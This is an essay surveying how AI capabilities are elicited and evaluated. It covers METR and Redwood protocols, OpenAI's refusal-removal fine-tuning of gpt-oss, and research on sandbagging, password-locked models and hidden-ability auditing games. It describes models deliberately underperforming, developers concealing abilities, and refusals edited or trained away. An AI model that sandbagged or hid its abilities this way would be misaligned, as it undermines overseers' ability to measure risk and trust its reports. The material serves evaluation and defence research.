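Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, developed the account of capability as reliable success when "trying". On this account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings of the software that runs the model. "Trying" in this sense does not imply that the model has a mind.

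One suggested way to test whether a model is using an ability is to vary the question. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it will still answer 57 if the person changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding. A model that was adding would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording did.

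Evaluators who follow this account throw away every output that was not an attempt, including refusals, and look at how often the rest succeed.

The account gives an odd result for a model whose refusal training worked perfectly. It implies that the model can produce hate speech if it would succeed whenever it tried, even if no prompt could ever get it to do so. Philosophers raised the same problem in the 1960s about people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and mention that it might be fixed by counting only actions that a model has some real likelihood of taking.

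The original account is more cautious for judging danger, because anyone with the weights could make the model try. The repaired version better describes what customers could get if the company kept the weights private and didn't let them fine-tune the model.

### Succeeding once in a thousand tries

Both versions require a model to succeed reliably, but it isn't obvious how reliably. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It could in principle print a working exploit, but it would be silly to say it can write exploits. If it chose from 100,000 word pieces, its chance of producing one particular text of 100 pieces would be 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

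A model that writes a working exploit once in a thousand tries is different, because luck can't plausibly explain even one success. The model is still poor at programming by ordinary standards, but someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one working exploit, and with 3,000 runs the chance is 95%. Harding and Sharadin accept that the bar should depend on the harm, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

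How dangerous a given success rate is should also depend on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker can run each exploit on a test machine and keep the one that works. A beginner with a thousand laboratory procedures, only one of them correct, would have no quick way to identify the correct one. The same success rate could therefore be dangerous in cybersecurity and nearly useless in biology.

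### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Suppose one model succeeds at a task only after fine-tuning on five examples, and another only after fine-tuning on 5,000. On Harding and Sharadin's account, fine-tuning creates a new model, so neither original model has passed. But they allow that if the fine-tuning took very little computing, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

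*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how a few examples could be enough. If someone asks a model "What is 2 + 2?", it could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show it which kind of answer the person wants without teaching it arithmetic.

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), puts a number on how much the model learned from the training examples that also helps it with new ones:

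EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first example just before it trains on it, ℓ₂ is the same for the second, and so on for all n examples. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A coin-flip guess on a yes-or-no question has a loss of one bit, and a confident right answer has a loss close to zero.

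Imagine two models that both start by guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions and both end up always right, so that L is zero. The first gets everything right after a single example, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second keeps guessing for 2,000 examples before it gets everything right, so its EDL is 2,000 bits. Both models would have scored 50% on a test before training and 100% on a test afterwards. Only the difference in EDL would suggest that the first model already had the ability and the second had to learn it.

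Experiments on real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar standard, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers instead trained only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Large models have billions of weights, so changes this small probably add very little new knowledge.

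By this standard, the model that needed five examples had a latent capability and the one that needed 5,000 probably didn't, but there is no sharp line between the two cases. EDL varies with the training method, and some of the early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers. Evaluators also need a successful training run before the measure is much use, so it can help explain why a model now succeeds but can't rule out a latent capability in a model that still fails.

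The distinction matters because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while having to teach a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier. Still, having to collect 5,000 examples isn't much of a barrier if they are already on the internet. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore consider what others could easily teach the model as well as what it can already do.

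### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how dangerous a model will be in a particular setting. (Redwood is an AI safety research group.) A failed test can only provide such a limit if four things are true:

1. The task was fair.
2. The model was set to try.
3. The testers put in as much effort as a determined user would.
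4. They made enough attempts.

Failing a task doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if something unrelated to that ability made the task impossible. Beth Barnes of METR gave an example in her conversation with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Testers might check a task on a researcher's laptop, then run the model from a data centre, where a website blocks it as a bot and it scores zero.

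The best protection is to have people complete the task in the same environment the model will use, as METR's contractors do for most of its tasks, and then read the records of failed runs. Even a task that people can complete can be a bad measure of ability. Barnes recalled a research engineer at Anthropic who scored nothing on one of METR's tasks because they spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work.

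Failing a test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was set up to try. Models give up surprisingly easily. In its 2024 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, METR gave the model a code computed from an unknown word and asked it to find the word. The model ran one search, found nothing, and submitted "fence" as its answer. Barnes said that a pretrained model almost hides its abilities by default, because it may be imitating a person who gets things wrong.

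Testers can reduce this problem by using a version without refusal training and by leaving out runs in which the model made no real attempt. They should also report how many runs they left out. If only five runs in a hundred were real attempts, five failures are very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. These steps would not catch a model that deliberately gave plausible wrong answers.

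Simply counting GPT-4o's failed runs would clearly have understated what the model could do. METR reviewed 152 of these runs and judged that 68 reflected a real limit on the model's ability. Another 78 involved mistakes that looked easy to fix with general improvements to the model's training or scaffold, and the last six seemed to need task-specific changes. METR then took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to that point, and had the model choose again until it avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. The same fix would probably rescue a smaller share of all the failures, because METR had picked runs with an easily corrected fault.

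Redwood compares the testers with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the terrorists likely to act alone, but it doesn't have more than the whole research community, which may publish better methods a year later. A developer that keeps control of the model can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds.

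Testers can also help a model too much. If their prompt contains the key idea for a task, the model's success partly reflects their own work. Barnes therefore recommends developing prompts and other improvements on one set of tasks and measuring the model on a separate set. Training the model on the test task carries the same risk. Redwood suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably be trained to misbehave whenever it saw the date "2024".

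Barnes said she would be more reassured if a model could not learn a necessary skill, such as recognising when a plan has failed, even with fine-tuning. But she added that in most cases a model trained on a reasonably large set of examples does about as well as people. She concluded that evaluators had no good evidence of upper limits on what models could do. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

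### GPT-4o's 100 failures

The number of attempts is the only condition evaluators can check with simple mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of the skills a model would need to copy itself, improve itself and gain resources. In one task, the model had to use a cloud account to set up an open-source language model. Other tasks were easier versions with hints, or covered only part of the job. GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials.

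If the trials were independent and the true success rate was p, the chance of getting no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So the 95% upper bound is about 3%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.) That sounds low, but a user can also try 100 times:

| True success rate | Chance that testers see 0 successes in 100 | Chance that a user succeeds at least once in 100 |
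|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 3% | 5% | 95% |

If a model's true success rate is 1%, testers who try 100 times would see no successes more than a third of the time, yet a user who also tries 100 times would probably succeed. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that an equally persistent user would fail. To be 95% confident that a user with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of success, testers would need to see about 5,800 failures and no successes.

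*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to run fewer trials. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries a model will receive from the public. It assumes that the public will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which is doubtful for an attacker who is searching for queries that produce the behaviour.

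The calculation for GPT-4o also assumes that the trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, which is unlikely because they covered several tasks. If a test consists of five tasks with 20 trials each, failing all 20 trials of one task only puts an upper bound of about 14% on the model's success rate for that task. Trials can also share a cause of failure. If a fault in the scaffold stops the model every time, 100 runs are no more informative than one, and a user who fixes the fault could succeed often.

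The details of the failed runs are better evidence. In most of them GPT-4o completed individual steps, such as logging in to a server, but often spent a long time on simple mistakes. A score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the job about 0.6% of the time and probably fail all 100 trials. If a later model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete the job about 11% of the time.

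OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for autonomous action. This seems right for the model as it was in 2024, mainly because it struggled with simple things. Its 100 test failures alone would not have justified much confidence in that rating.

### Why a pass is stronger evidence than a failure

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under *some* conditions. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions that works, but to prove that it lacks the ability, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and setting that anyone might try.

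Suppose, for example, that testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. A model with the ability passes their test 60% of the time, because the test is hard and they haven't found the best prompt. A model without it passes 1% of the time, through luck or a marking error. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises from 50% to 98%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 29%.

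The argument depends on that 1% being small, and sometimes it isn't. A few of GPT-4o's runs passed OpenAI's automated marking, but people who checked them found that the model had not completed the task. In one, it had started a web server that accepted requests in the right form but had no language model behind it. Without the manual check, OpenAI would have reported a success rate above zero.

A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested if its training data included the test material. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset that researchers used to test reasoning about cause and effect.

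Memorised answers can still be dangerous. A model that has memorised how to make a known weapon may be unable to devise a new one, but it could help a user who wants only the known weapon.

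## Ways of drawing out ability, and how much they change the result

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores because one team wrote a better prompt, supplied better tools or trained the model a little further. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between the score a model received and the score it would have received with better elicitation. Researchers estimate the gap by testing one model with different elicitation methods and comparing the scores.

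### Early estimates from 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results of METR's 12-task pilot. GPT-4-launch completed a few more tasks than GPT-4-early in nearly the same scaffold. OpenAI had trained the launch version to be more helpful and harmless, not to be better at renting servers or running programs, so the extra skill may have been a side effect of that training.

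This comparison is weak evidence. GPT-4-early could take in only about 6,000 words at once, roughly a quarter of what the launch version could, and each agent tried each task only once. Kinniment and colleagues present the result as a possible example of what fine-tuning can do. They also found that one of their agents ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks repeating itself in a loop, which slightly different training or software might have broken.

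Later that year, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many such improvements on a common scale. They estimated how much more computing a developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers can measure an improvement by how much more computing it would take to train a model that does equally well without it. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computing.

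| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Giving solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on tests of facts and arithmetic | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
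| Running the model as an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 answers and keeping the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. They had little confidence in any single figure, and they took their results from other researchers' papers, a approach that probably favours methods that worked well. A gain of 26 on a maths test is also a much narrower improvement than training a model with 26 times the computing power, which would make it better at almost everything.

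The cost of these methods matters as much as the gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, which far more people can afford.

### Prompts and worked examples

Changing the prompt is the easiest method. The prompt affects what the model knows about its situation and what kind of answer it attempts. METR's guidelines for elicitation (2024) list some typical failures that have little to do with skill. A model may claim that it can't use the internet when it can, do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it, or wait for approval from a user who isn't there. A few sentences about the date, the tools and the time available can prevent many of these failures.

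Asking a model to reason step by step can help because the model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. Writing out its working lets it spread a hard problem over many words and use earlier results in later steps.

Worked examples are most useful for a base model, which has had no training in following instructions.

Testers can also lower a model's performance by accident. METR (2024) ran GPT-4 in two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple agent running the same model. A tester who had used only those programs could easily have attributed the poor results to the model.

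### Tools and memory

Tools let a model do things it does badly or not at all in text, such as calculating exactly or running a program to see whether it works. The scaffold also controls how much the model can see of its own earlier work. This can have a surprisingly large effect, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. A model has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and it scores better the fewer actions it needs compared with people. Like a long attack on a computer network, the games require a model to remember what it has tried, though they don't test dangerous capabilities.

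OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games in the standard test setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

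OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. Without any change to the model, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found an even larger difference. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores on a partly private set of games, in the standard setup and in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives those scores.

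| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted setup to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers general-purpose settings fair if testers report them along with the cost, but rejects setups built for one benchmark.

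For a test of dangerous capability, the adapted setup is the better guide, because an attacker has no reason to use a model with half its memory switched off. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted setup, with an older model's 7.8%, from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is still a large improvement, but the comparison people made also included the effect of better software.

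ARC Prize tried a third setup in which GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. The model wrote programs for each game to read the board, search for routes and check its predictions. Testers may gain less from building tools in advance when a model can build its own, but they have to give it a place and enough time to run them.

### Longer reasoning

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much a model reasons. More reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake or abandon a bad plan. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup.

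The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in the standard setup. The whole test cost about $26,000 at that setting, compared with nearly $50,000 with reasoning off. A tester who chose a lower setting to save money could have paid more for a worse result.

With the adapted setup, raising effort from low to maximum increased the model's score only from 98.0% to 98.6%. Once the model could keep its earlier reasoning, it needed to reason less before each move. Two methods may fix the same problem, so testers can't measure the gain from each separately and add the gains together.

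### Repeated attempts and selection

Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the results, as it can with exploits. Otherwise, testers can pick the most common answer or have a model rate the answers.

Taking a majority vote among a model's answers helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

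Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried several of these methods on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights. Voting did not improve its scores on biology tests. In cybersecurity, having the model suggest several next actions at each step and choose the best one helped only slightly.

Retrying improved results more but took many attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts because nobody would see the failures, but an attacker trying to stay hidden in a company's network probably couldn't.

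### Removing refusals

Removing refusals can raise a score from zero to a very high one. In the 2023 pilot, Kinniment and colleagues did this by hand. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a researcher changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan to accomplish it, and the model usually carried on. The change gave the agent no information about how to do the task. In one phishing test, the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions, but any one of those refusals could have ended the run if nobody had intervened.

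Developers can remove refusals more thoroughly by rewarding the model for complying. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss and brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After they undid the refusal training and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

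In cybersecurity, the same change made no difference, because gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks. Testers therefore need to check how often a model refuses on each test before judging how much refusals lower its score.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model general skills, such as using tools, following instructions and persisting at a long task, or it can train the model on tasks like those in the test. General fine-tuning had a large effect in METR's experiment, which used 195 tasks in programming, computer security, research and reasoning that METR had not used to develop its agents. METR ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, then improved the scaffold around the newest version.

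| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's training (June 2023), simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The June 2023 version with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training raised the success rate about sixfold, an increase roughly as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. That scaffold added web browsing and other tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these additions produced a gain of only eight points, which was not statistically significant.

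METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. But METR may have overestimated the gain from OpenAI's training, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may also have underestimated the gain from its own work, since it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. The tasks also weren't chosen to test dangerous abilities, and developers may leave more room for improvement on tasks they have no commercial reason to train for.

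The ARC-AGI-3 results show that large gaps can still occur with well-trained models. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work on long tasks, but the setup removed the memory that its training had relied on. Together, these experiments suggest that a test can miss most of a model's ability when something basic is absent, and that further work usually brings smaller gains once the basics are in place.

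### METR's protocol

METR designed its guidelines so that testers could estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without making all of that effort themselves. Testers first split the tasks into a development set and a test set. They use the development set to improve the prompt, the scaffold and the model, and the test set to measure the result.

After each stage, testers read the records of failed runs and sort the failures:

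- *Spurious failures* have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Refusals, crashes and badly formatted commands belong here.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical idea or lose track of its goal.
- *Trade-offs* have a fix that would help on one task but could hurt on others. For example, a model may run out of time because it checks every step too carefully, but checking less would cause mistakes elsewhere.

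Testers try to fix all three kinds of failure on the development set. For each spurious failure on the test set, they fix it and run the task again, continue the run from the point of failure, or count it as a success. They do not fix real failures there. They can treat trade-offs as spurious or, if they made a reasonable attempt to fix them during development, as real.

A failure is likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. The error should also go in the same direction each time. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a sentence in the prompt may help, but no single sentence will correct a model that sometimes underestimates the difficulty and sometimes overestimates it.

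In a companion document, METR (2024) recommends giving the model a computing budget worth at least twice the cost of human labour for the same task. It also recommends adding a safety margin to the final score to allow for later improvements in elicitation.

Suppose a company has 60 hacking tasks and has promised stronger safeguards if its model can do half of such tasks. The numbers here are invented. The company uses 20 tasks for development and keeps 40 for the test. The model passes 4 of the 20 development tasks, and the records show many refusals and a tool that cuts off long outputs. The company fixes both problems and improves the prompt, and the model then passes 8.

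On the test set, the model passes 12 tasks out of 40, or 30%. The company sorts the other 28:

| Kind of failure | Number | What the company does | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 8 | Fixes the problem and runs the task again | 5 |
| Trade-off | 4 | Leaves it, after trying to fix such failures in development | 0 |
| Real | 16 | Leaves it | 0 |

The score is now 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. If the company adds a margin of 10 percentage points, the result is 52.5%, and the company has to introduce the safeguards. Without the reruns, the result with the same margin would have been 40%, and the company would not have introduced them.

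The company also has to allow for chance. With 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 42.5% runs from about 27% to 58%, so the model might exceed the threshold even without the margin. In such cases, METR advises either rerunning the tests until the whole interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for choosing when to stop based on the results, or treating the model as above the threshold.

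The procedure's obvious weakness is its reliance on judgement. A company that wants a low score could label the eight spurious failures as real. METR suggests having outsiders read the records, and treating it as a warning sign if excluding or repeating runs lowers the total. It also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities until it sees a password. METR warns of the opposite mistake too, since treating real failures as spurious would overstate what the model can do.

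The size of the margin is even harder to justify. METR's eight-point gain is one possible guide, but it came from one model and one team. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, limit fine-tuning or respond when somebody finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities. So testing only the model as released would miss much of what people could do with it.

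OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the modified models, which they did not release.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing. The attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using the same training methods it uses for its own reasoning models.

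Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology, with web browsing, and in hacking puzzles, with a computer terminal. They kept the hardest puzzles for the final test. They then compared the model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High level in both fields, and with the best open-weight models from other companies.

In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the tasks. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

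In cybersecurity, by contrast, the training may have raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate another model's successful runs, and several ways of choosing among attempts, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

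They suggest the gain was so small because the two things that had helped most in biology helped little here. The model had no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped it make progress on only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to avoid such general mistakes, so extra practice at hacking did little to correct them.

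According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

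This is much stronger evidence than a count of refusals, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and budget. But "worst case" is too strong a description. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They found some evidence against that last possibility, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biological material in its original training, did no better on biology tests after similar further training.

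OpenAI compared gpt-oss with competitors' open-weight models but did not give those models the same harmful training, so it underestimated what people could already do with them. This overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, which strengthens the case that its release added little. The comparison does not address the risk, which Wallace and colleagues mention, that small increases from successive releases add up.

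### How much effort is enough

Redwood Research takes the view that testers should match a realistic attacker. Testers may still match a terrorist acting alone as methods improve, because both can read the same published research.

METR's standard is similar but easier to check. Testing meets it if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The testers only have to declare that they know of no easy way to do much better, and METR would ideally have a second team try afterwards. The testers don't have to prove that no improvement exists, and METR accepts that another team trying a hundred strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week. METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

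The opposing view is that testers should look for the most a model could do. Kinniment and colleagues argue that an assessment of a planned model should consider the most powerful agents that anyone might create from it, including with future methods. People are poor at predicting who will attack and with what resources, and a spy agency that steals the weights may have better engineers than the company's test team. Tests designed around typical users could therefore miss the attackers who matter most.

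Evaluators who seek a model's maximum ability cannot tell when they have reached it. A standard with no limit on effort would also treat a skill that takes millions of dollars to bring out the same as one that takes an afternoon, although far fewer people could use the first. The search can produce a more dangerous model than the one the company planned to release, and the company then has to protect the more dangerous model from theft.

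Wallace and colleagues partly combined the two approaches. They set a limit on the attacker's resources and tried to draw as much ability as possible from the model within that limit. This seems the most sensible method, provided the imagined attacker is strong and the testers publish their assumptions. Readers who think attackers will have more money or better data can then see where the estimate might fail.

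Davidson and colleagues recommend starting protective measures before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous, which leaves a safety buffer for what testers can't anticipate. If the company controls the weights, the buffer only has to cover improvements that people might find before the next test, but if it publishes them, it can't take them back, so the buffer has to cover every improvement that anyone finds for as long as people use the model.

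## Models that hide what they can do

Better prompts and tools help when a model fails a test by accident, but they may not help if somebody has trained the model to fail or if it fails on purpose. A low score can look the same in all three cases, so researchers have built models with hidden abilities and checked whether anyone can find those abilities.

### Four reasons for a low score

Sandbagging means that a model does worse on a test than it could, for a strategic reason and not by accident. It is one of four common reasons why a score may understate a model's ability:

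| Reason | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A tool cuts off long outputs | The records show real attempts, and the score rises when testers fix the tool |
| Trained refusal | The developer trained the model to decline questions about viruses | The model declines openly, and a version without refusal training scores higher |
| Concealment by the developer | A company trains its model to do badly when a regulator tests it | The training data reveal it, or the score depends on a trigger that has nothing to do with the task |
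| Sandbagging | The model expects a high score to delay its release | The score falls when the consequences change but the questions don't, or the model's reasoning mentions holding back |

Refusals are usually the easiest to recognise, and they can greatly change a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' score, as a warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. That implies about 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones, and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. The model was right on about 86% of the questions it answered fully, so refusals and incomplete answers probably explain why it fell short of 80%.

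The four causes can also overlap. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer who trains a model to stop refusing openly may end up with one that quietly gives worse answers. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a strategy of its own.

Another clue is a multiple-choice score well below chance, which neuropsychologists already use to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Someone who gets only 5 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform, but the models didn't systematically avoid the right answers. According to a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation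 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of the models had mostly chosen answers by their position in the list. That pattern is also suspicious, but a more capable model could in principle copy both the score and the typical mistakes of a weaker one.

### Password-locked models

To find out whether a method can uncover hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by fine-tuning capable ones to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could then measure the full ability with the password and try to recover it without.

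They did this with models of about 7 billion weights on programming, maths, exam questions and explaining bugs in code. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a whole worked solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

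The method worked less well with poor examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often scored far below its level with the password. This is a problem for the most capable models, because people may not be able to write answers as good as the ones a model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this limitation also weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used examples from an earlier Claude model.

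Testers who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them and reward the model for giving them. This recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming and in explaining bugs, but it worked badly in maths, because the model was imitating one so bad at maths that it almost never gave a correct answer to reward.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a partial solution that Ryd and colleagues later found. One team trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to undo this using only much weaker models as teachers. Training with rewards alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak teacher. Training the model first to imitate the teacher's answers, and then with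 rewards, recovered 88 to 99% of its full performance. The imitation broke the pattern of wrong answers, so the model began to try correct ones that the second stage could reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a natural case could be harder:

- A password lock is a simple rule, while a model's own reasons for holding back could depend on the situation in complicated ways.
- Before locking the models, the researchers had trained them to do the tasks well, which may have left the ability unusually easy to bring back.
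- A real model might never try a good answer, so rewards would have nothing to work on.
- A developer that wanted to hide an ability could also train the model to resist fine-tuning.

Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow. As a partial test of this, tiny models were trained with the lock from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still not much.

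### When one team hides an ability and another looks for it

Recovering an ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it, because extra training can also improve an honest model. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI studied this with a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two hid an ability, and the other three were honest but had been given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

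In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. The team caught one of the two models that were hiding capabilities and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

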